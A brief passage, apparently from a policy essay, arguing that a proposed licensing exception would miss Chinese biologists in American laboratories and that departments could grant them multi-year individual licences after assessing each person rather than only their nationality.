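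Such an exception would cover most of the people developers now need, but not Chinese biologists working in American laboratories, some of whom know more about particular pathogens than any available American. The departments could still issue each of these biologists an individual licence, covering several years and a defined set of tests, if they were willing to assess the person as well as their nationality.
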